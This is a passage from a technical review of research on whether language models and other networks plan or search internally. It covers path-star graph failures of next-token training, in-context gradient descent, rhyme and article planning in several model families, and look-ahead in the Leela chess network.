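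### How the correct answer can hide the hard step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) devised a task that looks easier than these, but the models they trained on it did no better than chance. It uses a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from one start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Adding a place G and a road D→G turns the six-place map into a small path-star graph, with the paths A, B, D, G and A, C, E, F. The prompt lists the roads in random order and then gives the start and the goal, and the model must write the whole path. Only the first move involves a choice, and it is easy to make by working backwards from the goal. If the goal is F, the only road into it comes from E, and the only road into E comes from C.

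Standard training fails to teach this in four steps:

1. The correct answer is A, C, E, F. As always in next-token training, the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in its input, a practice known as *teacher forcing*.
2. When the network has to predict E, its input already contains C. Only one road leaves C, so looking up that road gives E. The same lookup then leads from E to F. Neither step requires the goal.
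3. Because the lookup is simple and works for every token after the first move, training finds it quickly. The loss on those tokens falls almost to zero, and they stop teaching the network anything.
4. Only the first move, C, can now teach the network to use the goal. Predicting it takes a chain of backward lookups from F, and a single wrong lookup makes the answer no better than a guess. If there are ten candidate lookups at each of five steps, training has to find one combination among 100,000, with no reward for getting close.

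Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Without the shortcut, the network would have learned one backward lookup from F by predicting E, and would have needed only one more to predict C. They also prove, under assumptions about the learner, that learning from the first move alone takes time exponential in the number of lookups.

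Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths they were right about 1/d of the time, so roughly 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When given a random first move, the models in almost every setting followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, which shows that they had learned to follow a path but not to choose the right one.

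Writing the path in reverse solved the problem, even for networks trained from scratch, because every move then took only one lookup. Replacing the correct answer tokens in the input with dummy tokens, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt, worked on some of the easier graphs. In one successful run, the network learned the later positions on the path first, as expected if it was working backwards.

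### Repairs to next-token training

The shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained networks to predict only the first move, which left no later tokens for a shortcut to exploit, and the networks still failed. So the damage comes from losing the tokens from which they could have learned the intermediate lookups, and removing the shortcut does not help unless they can learn those lookups another way. Prompt format also mattered. Every run succeeded on graphs with two to five paths when the prompt put the question before the map and listed each path's roads in order.

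Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then made the original task, with its edges in random order, learnable through several small changes to ordinary next-token training. He hid some of the answer tokens, asked for a route to a random place on the path instead of its end, or mixed paths of different lengths. Training on trees and testing on path-stars also worked. He argues that each change works because it gives the network smaller versions of the same problem to learn from. None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew.

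One of Frydenlund's failed experiments may be better evidence of why the original task was difficult. He trained networks to write out the first and last place of every path, one pair at a time. This requires following each path from end to end but not choosing between paths, yet the networks learned it in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is putting the path together from its roads, and he warns against treating these tasks as substitutes for search in natural language.

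Another fix is to change the training objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 16-million-parameter networks on graphs with two paths of five nodes each. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When they added a second output that predicted the token after next, accuracy reached 100% with half a million examples. They used the extra output only in training, and at test time the network generated one token at a time as usual.

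In a simplified two-layer version of this network, training with the extra output led the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer could then find the place just before it. Huang and colleagues also tried binary trees, where the shortcut fails because every place on the route offers a choice. Next-token training made progress there, but predicting several tokens worked better in most settings. The benefit varied by task. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use a form of multi-token prediction, so not every base model has learned from the next token alone.

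Predicting more tokens does not fully solve the problem either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that networks with four multi-token outputs failed on a path-star graph with five paths, while a network trained to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved it perfectly.

Recent results show that the path-star task is a counterexample to next-token learning only beyond a certain depth, though *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a textbook counterexample. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters to predict only the first move. It learned the task when paths had three places after the start but failed when they had four, and making the network larger did not change this. The shortest paths that Frydenlund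 used and the paths in Huang and colleagues' two-path graphs also had four places after the start, just past this limit. A small transformer can learn the example above, which has three.

Xu and colleagues also tested large pretrained models. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached a depth of five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. Outsiders could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so it might be able to learn greater depths. Some models fine-tuned at depth five performed above chance at depths up to eight, although training directly on depths six to eight never raised performance above chance. This suggests that the procedure is harder to learn than to carry out. When the training data included written backtracking traces, models handled 20 steps after only 20 updates.

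Saparov and colleagues got much further partly because their training data mixed short and long look-aheads, so a network could learn the short cases and then extend the same method, whereas Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, and it often contains local hints, which path-star graphs deliberately leave out. We therefore can't infer much from the limits of five and seven about how deeply a model can search on other kinds of problem. Those limits do show that training can fail to find even a very simple search when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right.

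### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

A correct answer does not show whether a network considered other routes, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for traces of alternatives in networks' activations. They used networks built like GPT-3 Small, the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, and trained them on sentences from an artificial grammar and on path-finding problems with routes of four or six places.

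They first trained a separate network to compress large groups of activations into a small set of codes. They then measured the *mutual information* between a code A for the activations at the prompt and a code B for the final-layer activations at a later output token:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This measure is zero when one code doesn't help predict the other, and it rises as the prediction improves. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, so the computation at the prompt mostly concerned the next few words. In path-finding, it stayed high along the route. On the shorter routes, the activations at the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate place than about the first, which is consistent with working backwards from the goal.

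To test whether the network also represented routes it did not write, the researchers gave each map two correct routes and one decoy, with no intermediate places in common. On the problems the network solved, they measured how much information its prompt activations contained about the unwritten correct route and about the decoy. The ratio of the first to the second was 7.60 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. So the network retained something about the other correct route, though much less distinctly when the routes were long.

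Tracing roads backwards from the goal would produce the same pattern, since it would mark both correct routes and skip the decoy. Such tracing could count as search, but mutual information measures only association. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the information about the other route to see whether the choice changed, so their result is evidence that several candidates are present, but not that the network evaluates or chooses between them. Training the network to predict several upcoming tokens raised accuracy on long routes to 85% but did not consistently change these measures of planning. The paper's one analysis of ordinary text found information about the next token mostly in the later layers and at the most recent positions, which provides little evidence about alternatives.

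### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Some small transformers carry out a different kind of optimisation. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on prompts, each containing examples of a new, randomly chosen linear rule. Each example paired an input x_i with an output y_i, and the network had to predict the output for one more input, x. Because its weights stayed fixed during prediction, it had to infer the rule from the prompt.

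A standard way to find such a rule W is to minimise the squared error over the N examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

One step of gradient descent, starting from W = 0 with step size η, gives this prediction for x:

(η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

An attention layer without the usual softmax can compute exactly this sum. It scores each example by how well x_i matches x, multiplies the score by y_i, and adds up the results. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3. The scores are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With η = 0.4, the prediction is (0.4 / 2) × 30 = 6, which fits the rule "double the input". With η = 0.2, the first layer would predict 3. A second layer could subtract what the first step accounts for and fit the remainder, raising the prediction to 4.5.

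Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out weights that implement gradient descent, then trained networks from random starting weights. A trained single-layer network's predictions closely matched those of one well-tuned gradient step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent but matched a variant of it that also transforms the inputs.

This is optimisation, but it does not pass all three tests for search. The network holds one current solution, which each layer adjusts, and never compares alternatives. It does measure error, as the gap between each y_i and the current prediction. Changing the evaluation is the hardest test to apply. Editing the example outputs changes the answer, much as changing the goal does on the map. But a researcher could not make the network minimise absolute error instead by editing its activations, because squared error is built into the weights.

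Researchers dispute which algorithm these networks learn. *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (Fu et al., 2023) found that predictions from successive layers of ordinary transformers matched an iterative form of Newton's method. This method uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient, and needs exponentially fewer steps than gradient descent. But several algorithms can produce similar predictions on linear problems, so matching outputs cannot show which one a network runs.

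A bigger dispute is whether any of this applies to language models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression prompts, with the examples laid out in a convenient format. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) used the pretrained language model LLaMA-7B to compare learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's predictions in different ways, and the order of the examples affected them to different degrees.

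## Planning inside large language models

Researchers usually cannot control a large language model's training data, so they look in its activations for signs of words it has not yet produced. Such signs can be evidence of planning as defined earlier, but search would also require the model to select from several candidate words.

### Preparation or by-product

A probe on the activations at one token can often predict something about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offered two possible explanations. The first, *pre-caching*, is that training leads a network to compute things at one position that only later positions need. The second, *breadcrumbs*, is that the features that help with the next token happen to help with later tokens too.

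Next-token training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. Let θ_i stand for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and L_j for the loss on the prediction at position j. The full gradient is then

∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} L_j

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i adjust the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained some networks without the j > i terms. These *myopic* networks could still read earlier activations, but their training never favored computing information useful only at later positions.

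Ordinary training taught networks to pre-cache in an artificial task. Each position n held a random number x_n. The network usually had to output x_n itself, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The easiest way to produce that sum is to compute sin(10x_n) at each position n and store it, although the output at n never uses it. Ordinary two-layer networks learned to do this even at p = 0.01, where a stored value had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The myopic networks did little better than a network that always outputs zero.

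The difference between normal and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch, and the loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that received only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with size in the Pythia family of base models, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But they started those runs from finished checkpoints, so part of the gap in the larger models may come from losing what they had already learned.

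*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in tiny networks trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for normal training. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 needed so little pre-caching. The myopic networks learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normal ones, but pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

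Rofin and colleagues also point out a third way a network can acquire features that do not help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it is not. A researcher who finds such a feature cannot assume that the network computed it there to help predict later tokens.

They then examined Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google with about two billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted:

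Q = (total shift in the later predictions) / (shift in the next prediction)

A feature with a high Q mainly serves later tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens further ahead, and the maps relied less on high-Q features. If pre-caching explained why activations predict upcoming words, the maps should have relied mostly on those features. Rofin and colleagues call their result strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

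This result is an average over general text, in which most words need no preparation. Ma and Rui found something similar in larger models, where probes predicting eight tokens ahead on ordinary passages did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Planning could still occur where a particular word has to come later. Rofin and colleagues also found that features with very high or very low values of Q often concerned code and other formal text. Neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs implies search, because a network that stores sin(10x_n) for later has no alternatives to compare.

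### Two rhymes at the end of a line

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying planning because the first line restricts the last word of the second line but leaves the words before it open. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. The model had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot separate the contribution of pretraining from that of post-training.

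Their main tool was a *transcoder*, a substitute for the network's MLPs that people can read more easily. In its simplest form, it takes the input x of one MLP and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), then predicts the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is very long, but nearly all its entries are zero for any given text. Each entry is a *feature*, which ideally responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely. They can also set a feature to zero or scale it, and see how the model's output changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a version in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

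The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Without intervention, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a representation of "green", the line ended in "green", which neither rhymes nor fits.

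The suppression test meets both parts of the definition of planning, because it changed the last word and also changed the words before it to fit. A comparison leads naturally to an animal, and "a powerful" leads naturally to "habit". In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot examine. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations on the last word of the first line, where the sound of the rhyme enters the network.

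The model represents two candidates at once, so it passes the first of the three tests for search. The evidence that it evaluates them is much weaker. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" goes better with a carrot, but nobody has identified a signal that scores the two words for fit. The model may output "rabbit" only because the word "carrot" activates the "rabbit" features more strongly. In that case the same activation both produces the candidate and ranks it, which was the reason for not counting the softmax as search.

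The interventions do not settle the third test either. The test requires changing the evaluation while leaving the candidates in place, but suppressing "rabbit" removes a candidate. This is like deleting the road to C on the six-place map and finding that the network goes to B. A better experiment would keep both "rabbit" and "habit" active and change the line's required topic, say from hunger to routine, by editing only the activations that represent the topic. If the model then switched to "habit", its choice would depend on an evaluation.

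The injection of "green" is mild evidence against such an evaluation, because a process that checked each candidate for rhyme should have rejected the word. But a strong enough injection could override a check that normally works.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

An English speaker who is about to say "accountant" has to say "an" first. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this to test whether models plan one word beyond the one they are producing. They gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". Most of their work used post-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family.

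Planning can be split into two parts. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it could write "is" without knowing the answer, so this would involve only forward planning. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires backward planning as well.

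When the answer needed "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time, which is easy because "a" is the more common article. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", even when the answer needed "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with the 4-billion and 8-billion models and exceeded 80% with the 14-billion model.

In the models that succeeded, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the probability of "an" fell on examples that needed it. When they multiplied the features by five on examples that a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the coming noun matters mainly when it has to override it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not improve the answers.

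Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" promotes "an" through a planning step or simply because it resembles the output direction for "an". They repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence evidently passes through intermediate features that promote the right article. The network does therefore derive "an" from the upcoming noun.

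The researchers found a similar pattern with verbs. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1", and models with at least 8 billion parameters chose "is" every time. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. They gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, the models did much worse at choosing between "el" and "la", and few planning features were active. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, swapping the features for the coming noun changed the classifier word before it as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

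Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base versions of these models. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions did slightly better than the post-trained ones on the article task. Pretraining alone therefore teaches a model to choose an article that fits an upcoming noun. On the verb task, only the post-trained models learned to write "is" reliably. That task involves arithmetic, which they say was a focus of post-training.

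None of this requires search. The description of an accountant activates one word, and the network picks the article that matches it. The best models still produced the intended noun after the wrong article 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant", which suggests that they had selected a single word. A model that compared alternatives might have switched to "a bookkeeper".

### Where Qwen-3 keeps the rhyme

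Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, which require it over a longer distance. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. It usually looked up the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for sounds such as "-ayed" were active, and brought those sounds forward just in time to choose the last word.

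The researchers then suppressed the original sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features control the rhyme. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

Steering the model towards a new rhyme changed the wording of the line, but Hanna and Ameisen found that the new wording suited that rhyme no better than the original wording did. They deleted the last word of both the original line and the altered line and had the model complete each one. While they kept steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. When they stopped steering, it ended nearly 60% of the altered lines with the original rhyme.

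A minority of the couplets showed planning over a few words. In some, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting this feature in an unrelated story about a girl who sees a cat made the model add "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the attempts produced the target word in coherent text that the model had adapted to fit it.

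Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a network needs a different mechanism for each kind of preparation, so models learn it only after easier improvements have been exhausted. They add that teacher forcing may make models less likely to learn to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" in training is still given "an" as input at the next step.

Hanna and Ameisen also found evidence that a successful probe does not establish planning. Dong and colleagues had reported in 2025 that probes could predict attributes of a model's answer from the prompt, and they interpreted this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen tried a similar test with stories in which the next sentence had to introduce an animal. For some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a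 prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually it did not change its animal at all. The information may have been stored in several places, but the sentences gave little sign of preparation, with wording such as "A small, curious" that could come before almost any animal.

### The line break in Gemma

Ma and Rui's patching experiments show where different models get the rhyme from. They patched between prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", one layer at a time, either at that word or at the line break.

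In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word at any layer changed the rhyme, while patching the line break had almost no effect. These models seem to retrieve the rhyme sound from the word "fright" each time they use it. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break at layer 33 redirected 63% of the completions to the new rhyme.

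That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui checked it with a second method on ten rhyme sounds. They added the average difference between two rhymes to the activations at the line break, and doing this in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is small, but there is little reason to doubt that the effect exists.

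Gemma-3-27B copies the rhyme to the line break mainly through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, and uses it from there. When the changed last word could influence the line break only through these heads, 57% of the completions took the new rhyme, which was 90% of the full effect. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the MLPs.

Size alone does not explain why other models lack this mechanism, since Llama-3.1-70B lacks it and is more than twice as large as the model that has it. Ma and Rui do not say whether they used base or post-trained versions, but Maar and colleagues tested both.

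### Twenty-three models and a disagreement

Maar and colleagues examined 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at one token. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they used

v = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in "-ain" − average activation for lines ending in "-ick")

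Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in the smallest base models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This result agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2. The effect at the line break appeared in both the base and post-trained versions, so pretraining must have produced it, but the post-trained models rhymed more reliably than their base versions.

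Maar and colleagues conclude that all language models with at least one billion parameters plan this way. But Hanna and Ameisen found almost no backward planning in couplets, and Nainani and colleagues found none when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet. The post-trained version ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but its "habit" features affected the output only at the final word. The groups disagree mostly because they counted different things as planning.

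The weakest evidence for universal planning comes from steering at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues argue that an intervention there could not predictably change the later rhyme unless that position held a representation of the plan. But any model that can rhyme has to use the sound of a word like "brick" at some point, so changing that sound would redirect the rhyme even in a model that did no planning before the final word of the second line. Steering at the last word of the first line also works mostly in the lower layers, as one would expect if it changed the identity of the word. A rhyme stored at the line break is better evidence of preparation, because the line break has no sound of its own. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in that sound, but not at the end of the couplet, when no further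 rhyme is due.

Their better evidence comes from the words in the middle of the line. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the model fill in the ending without seeing the first line. If a model had prepared for "trick" while writing the line, for example, then given only "And stood for years, enduring every", it should produce a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. All the models did so. After steering toward a new rhyme, they produced that rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering.

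Hanna and Ameisen's test was harder to pass. They left the first line in place, so the model could look up the rhyme directly, and a small hint in the wording would hardly matter. They also compared the altered wording with the original, while Maar and colleagues compared their results with a chance rate. Both findings can be right if the middle of the line slightly favours the rhyme but seldom enough to determine it when the model can also read the first line. The groups also changed the rhyme by different means, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their method of finding sound features misses many.

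Another reason the results differ from those of Nainani and colleagues is that their criteria require a feature for one particular later word, while Maar and colleagues steered towards a whole family of rhymes. The circuit that Nainani and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B did contain features for sounds, but their criteria do not count these as a plan for "habit". When Maar and colleagues steered models towards one specific word, either "light" or "night", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, much less than when they steered between rhyme families. These models seem to store mainly a constraint on the last word and to choose the word itself later.

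A similar difference in measurement explains the differing results on "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen looked at each model's top choice, which was always "a" in their smallest models. Maar and colleagues measured how often each article appeared, and could shift the balance in all 23 models by steering towards a different noun. A weak influence from the coming noun can change these frequencies without changing the top choice.

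| Study | Models | Post-trained? | Effect of the interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | A word suppressed or injected at the line break changes the ending; suppression also changes the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes, with base versions checked on articles and verbs | A coming noun controls the article in larger models; wording in couplets rarely prepares for the rhyme |
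| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families, up to 70 billion parameters | Not stated | The line break controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Both | The last word controls the rhyme in all models, the line break mainly in two |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Both for code, post-trained for the couplet | No plan for a specific rhyme; plans for later tokens in some programs |

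Two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information in the post-trained Gemma 2 9B. Maar and colleagues examined points where steering changed the next word, for instance from "every trick" to "sun and rain". When they gave only these two heads their steered activations, they reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they influence the output only at certain words, usually late in the line. In Gemma 3 27B, blocking attention to either the last word or the line break did little harm to the rhyming, but blocking both ruined it. Each position can partly substitute for the other, so a failed intervention at one does not show that the model does not use it.

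A stored rhyme sound is less like search than the two words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it narrows the possible endings without listing them. Searching over constraints is possible, as noted earlier. The model would have to evaluate several rhyme sounds and choose one, but in a couplet the first line has already fixed the sound.

### Competing plans in a base model

Models have more freedom when writing programs than when writing couplets, because one programming task often has several solutions. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short Python problems that the post-trained Gemma-2-2B had solved. They could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote the digit, when it was about to write a comma.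 When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. This comparison favours the post-trained model, because the researchers had selected only problems that it solved. The activations are more informative, and show that in many cases the base model also planned, but sometimes for the wrong token and sometimes for two incompatible tokens at once.

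The clearest case was a problem about tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model had features representing two plans, one for the "2" in the correct formula and one for a minus sign in a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. The post-trained model had only the plan for the "2".

This is the best evidence among these studies that next-token pretraining can produce two competing plans. It has the same gap as the rhyme experiment, because the researchers removed one alternative but did not change how the model judged them. The outcome also gives little sign of judgement, since the base model followed whichever plan was stronger. Testing both formulas on n = 2 could have shown which was correct, because the first two triangular numbers, 1 and 3, add up to 4. The correct formula gives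 4 and the other gives 3.

Maar and colleagues used a counting problem to test whether a model works back from an answer. They told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asked how many remained. The model normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone therefore did not produce the new number, and the steering must have changed a representation of the number. The effect was strong for this question but much weaker on average. Here too, the model planned toward a single answer, which it got by subtraction.

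Behavioural tests come closer to showing selection, because they can require a model to tell one alternative from another. For example, GPT-5.4 succeeded on path-star graphs without written reasoning, as described in the previous section. But it might have traced one path back from the goal without representing the others, and outsiders cannot inspect its activations to find out. GPT-5.4 was also post-trained, so its success does not show what pretraining alone would have taught it.

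## Chess, Sokoban and looped language networks

Reinforcement learning usually gives a language model a new training signal and also leads it to write longer chains of thought, which give it more sequential computation before it answers. Comparing base models with reasoning models therefore can't show which change matters for search. Other networks help separate the two. The chess network Leela learned by imitation and chooses a move in one pass without loops. Agents for the puzzle game Sokoban have loops and learned from reward, while looped language models learned by predicting text.

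### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied what the network computes in a single forward pass, without the tree search.

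They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one, and a player who does not look that far ahead sees only that White loses a knight.

Activation patching showed that the network uses information about the third move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that affected this network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the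 changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the weight connecting those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. Blocking the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

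This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about a half. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This comes closer to the third test for search than the rhyme experiments did, because both first moves remained available and only the information about what followed one of them changed.

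Cruz also found that the fifth and, more weakly, the seventh move influenced the choice in some puzzles. The attention head in layer 12 responded to particular patterns of destination squares wherever they occurred in the sequence. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, a pattern matcher that represents two continuations and shifts away from the one whose outcome has been disturbed already meets most of the requirements in the working definition of search, at a depth of about three moves.

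The network sometimes ranks the correct move first in an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out its top move after every layer and found 8,648 puzzles where this happened. All three signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves began a line that sacrificed material, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Its late layers seem to have a general bias toward safe play that can override the result of look-ahead.

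### A training target made by search

Leela's training data already contain the results of search. To produce them, a tree search guided by a Leela network plays games against itself. At each position, the program records N(a), the number of times the search tried move a. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities, p(a), to match the shares of these visits:

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b), with loss − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

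The loss for predicting moves has the same form as next-token loss, except that the target is a distribution over moves rather than a single observed token. A second output from the same layers learns to predict who wins. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained on searches guided by an earlier network, so it never received a reward for its own moves.

Each of Leela's training examples records the result of a search, which ordinary text does only occasionally. But the examples contain only the visit counts for the first move, not the lines the search examined. The network apparently learned to look ahead anyway, because this helped it predict the counts.

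In the puzzles where the network overrides the correct move, it seems to carry over a tendency towards safe play that worked in most of its training games. The training target does not explain these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original search on those positions, on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the loss would have favoured the solution had the positions appeared in training.

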